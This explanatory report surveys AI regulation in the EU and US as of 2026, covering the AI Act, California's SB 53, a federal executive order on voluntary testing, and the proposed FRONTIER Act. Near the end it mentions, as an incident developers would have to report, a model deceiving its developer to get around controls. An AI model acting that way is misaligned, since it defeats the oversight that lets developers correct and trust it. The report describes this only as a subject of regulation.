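Neither the European Union nor the United States requires companies to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU comes closer with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

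The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. Companies will have to manage risks, test their systems, check the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. In most cases a company will assess its own compliance. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

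California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. It does not let the state stop a release. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify*.

Federal testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies can decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

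The government has nevertheless restricted releases by other means. Gao reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it was using. The testing framework, finished in August, was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests measure anything useful.

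At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House to accept independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the promise, and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, create a public register of frontier developers and require a yearly check on whether auditors remain independent, according to *Congress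 moves at tech pace*. Companies would have to report some incidents even if no one had been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that outside assessors would check whether a developer had reduced risks enough that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This resembles the FDA's test for drugs, but the FDA usually has trial results for both benefits and risks. An AI developer would have forecasts, and large enough forecast benefits could justify almost any risk. Bostrom's figures, for example, would justify a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone.
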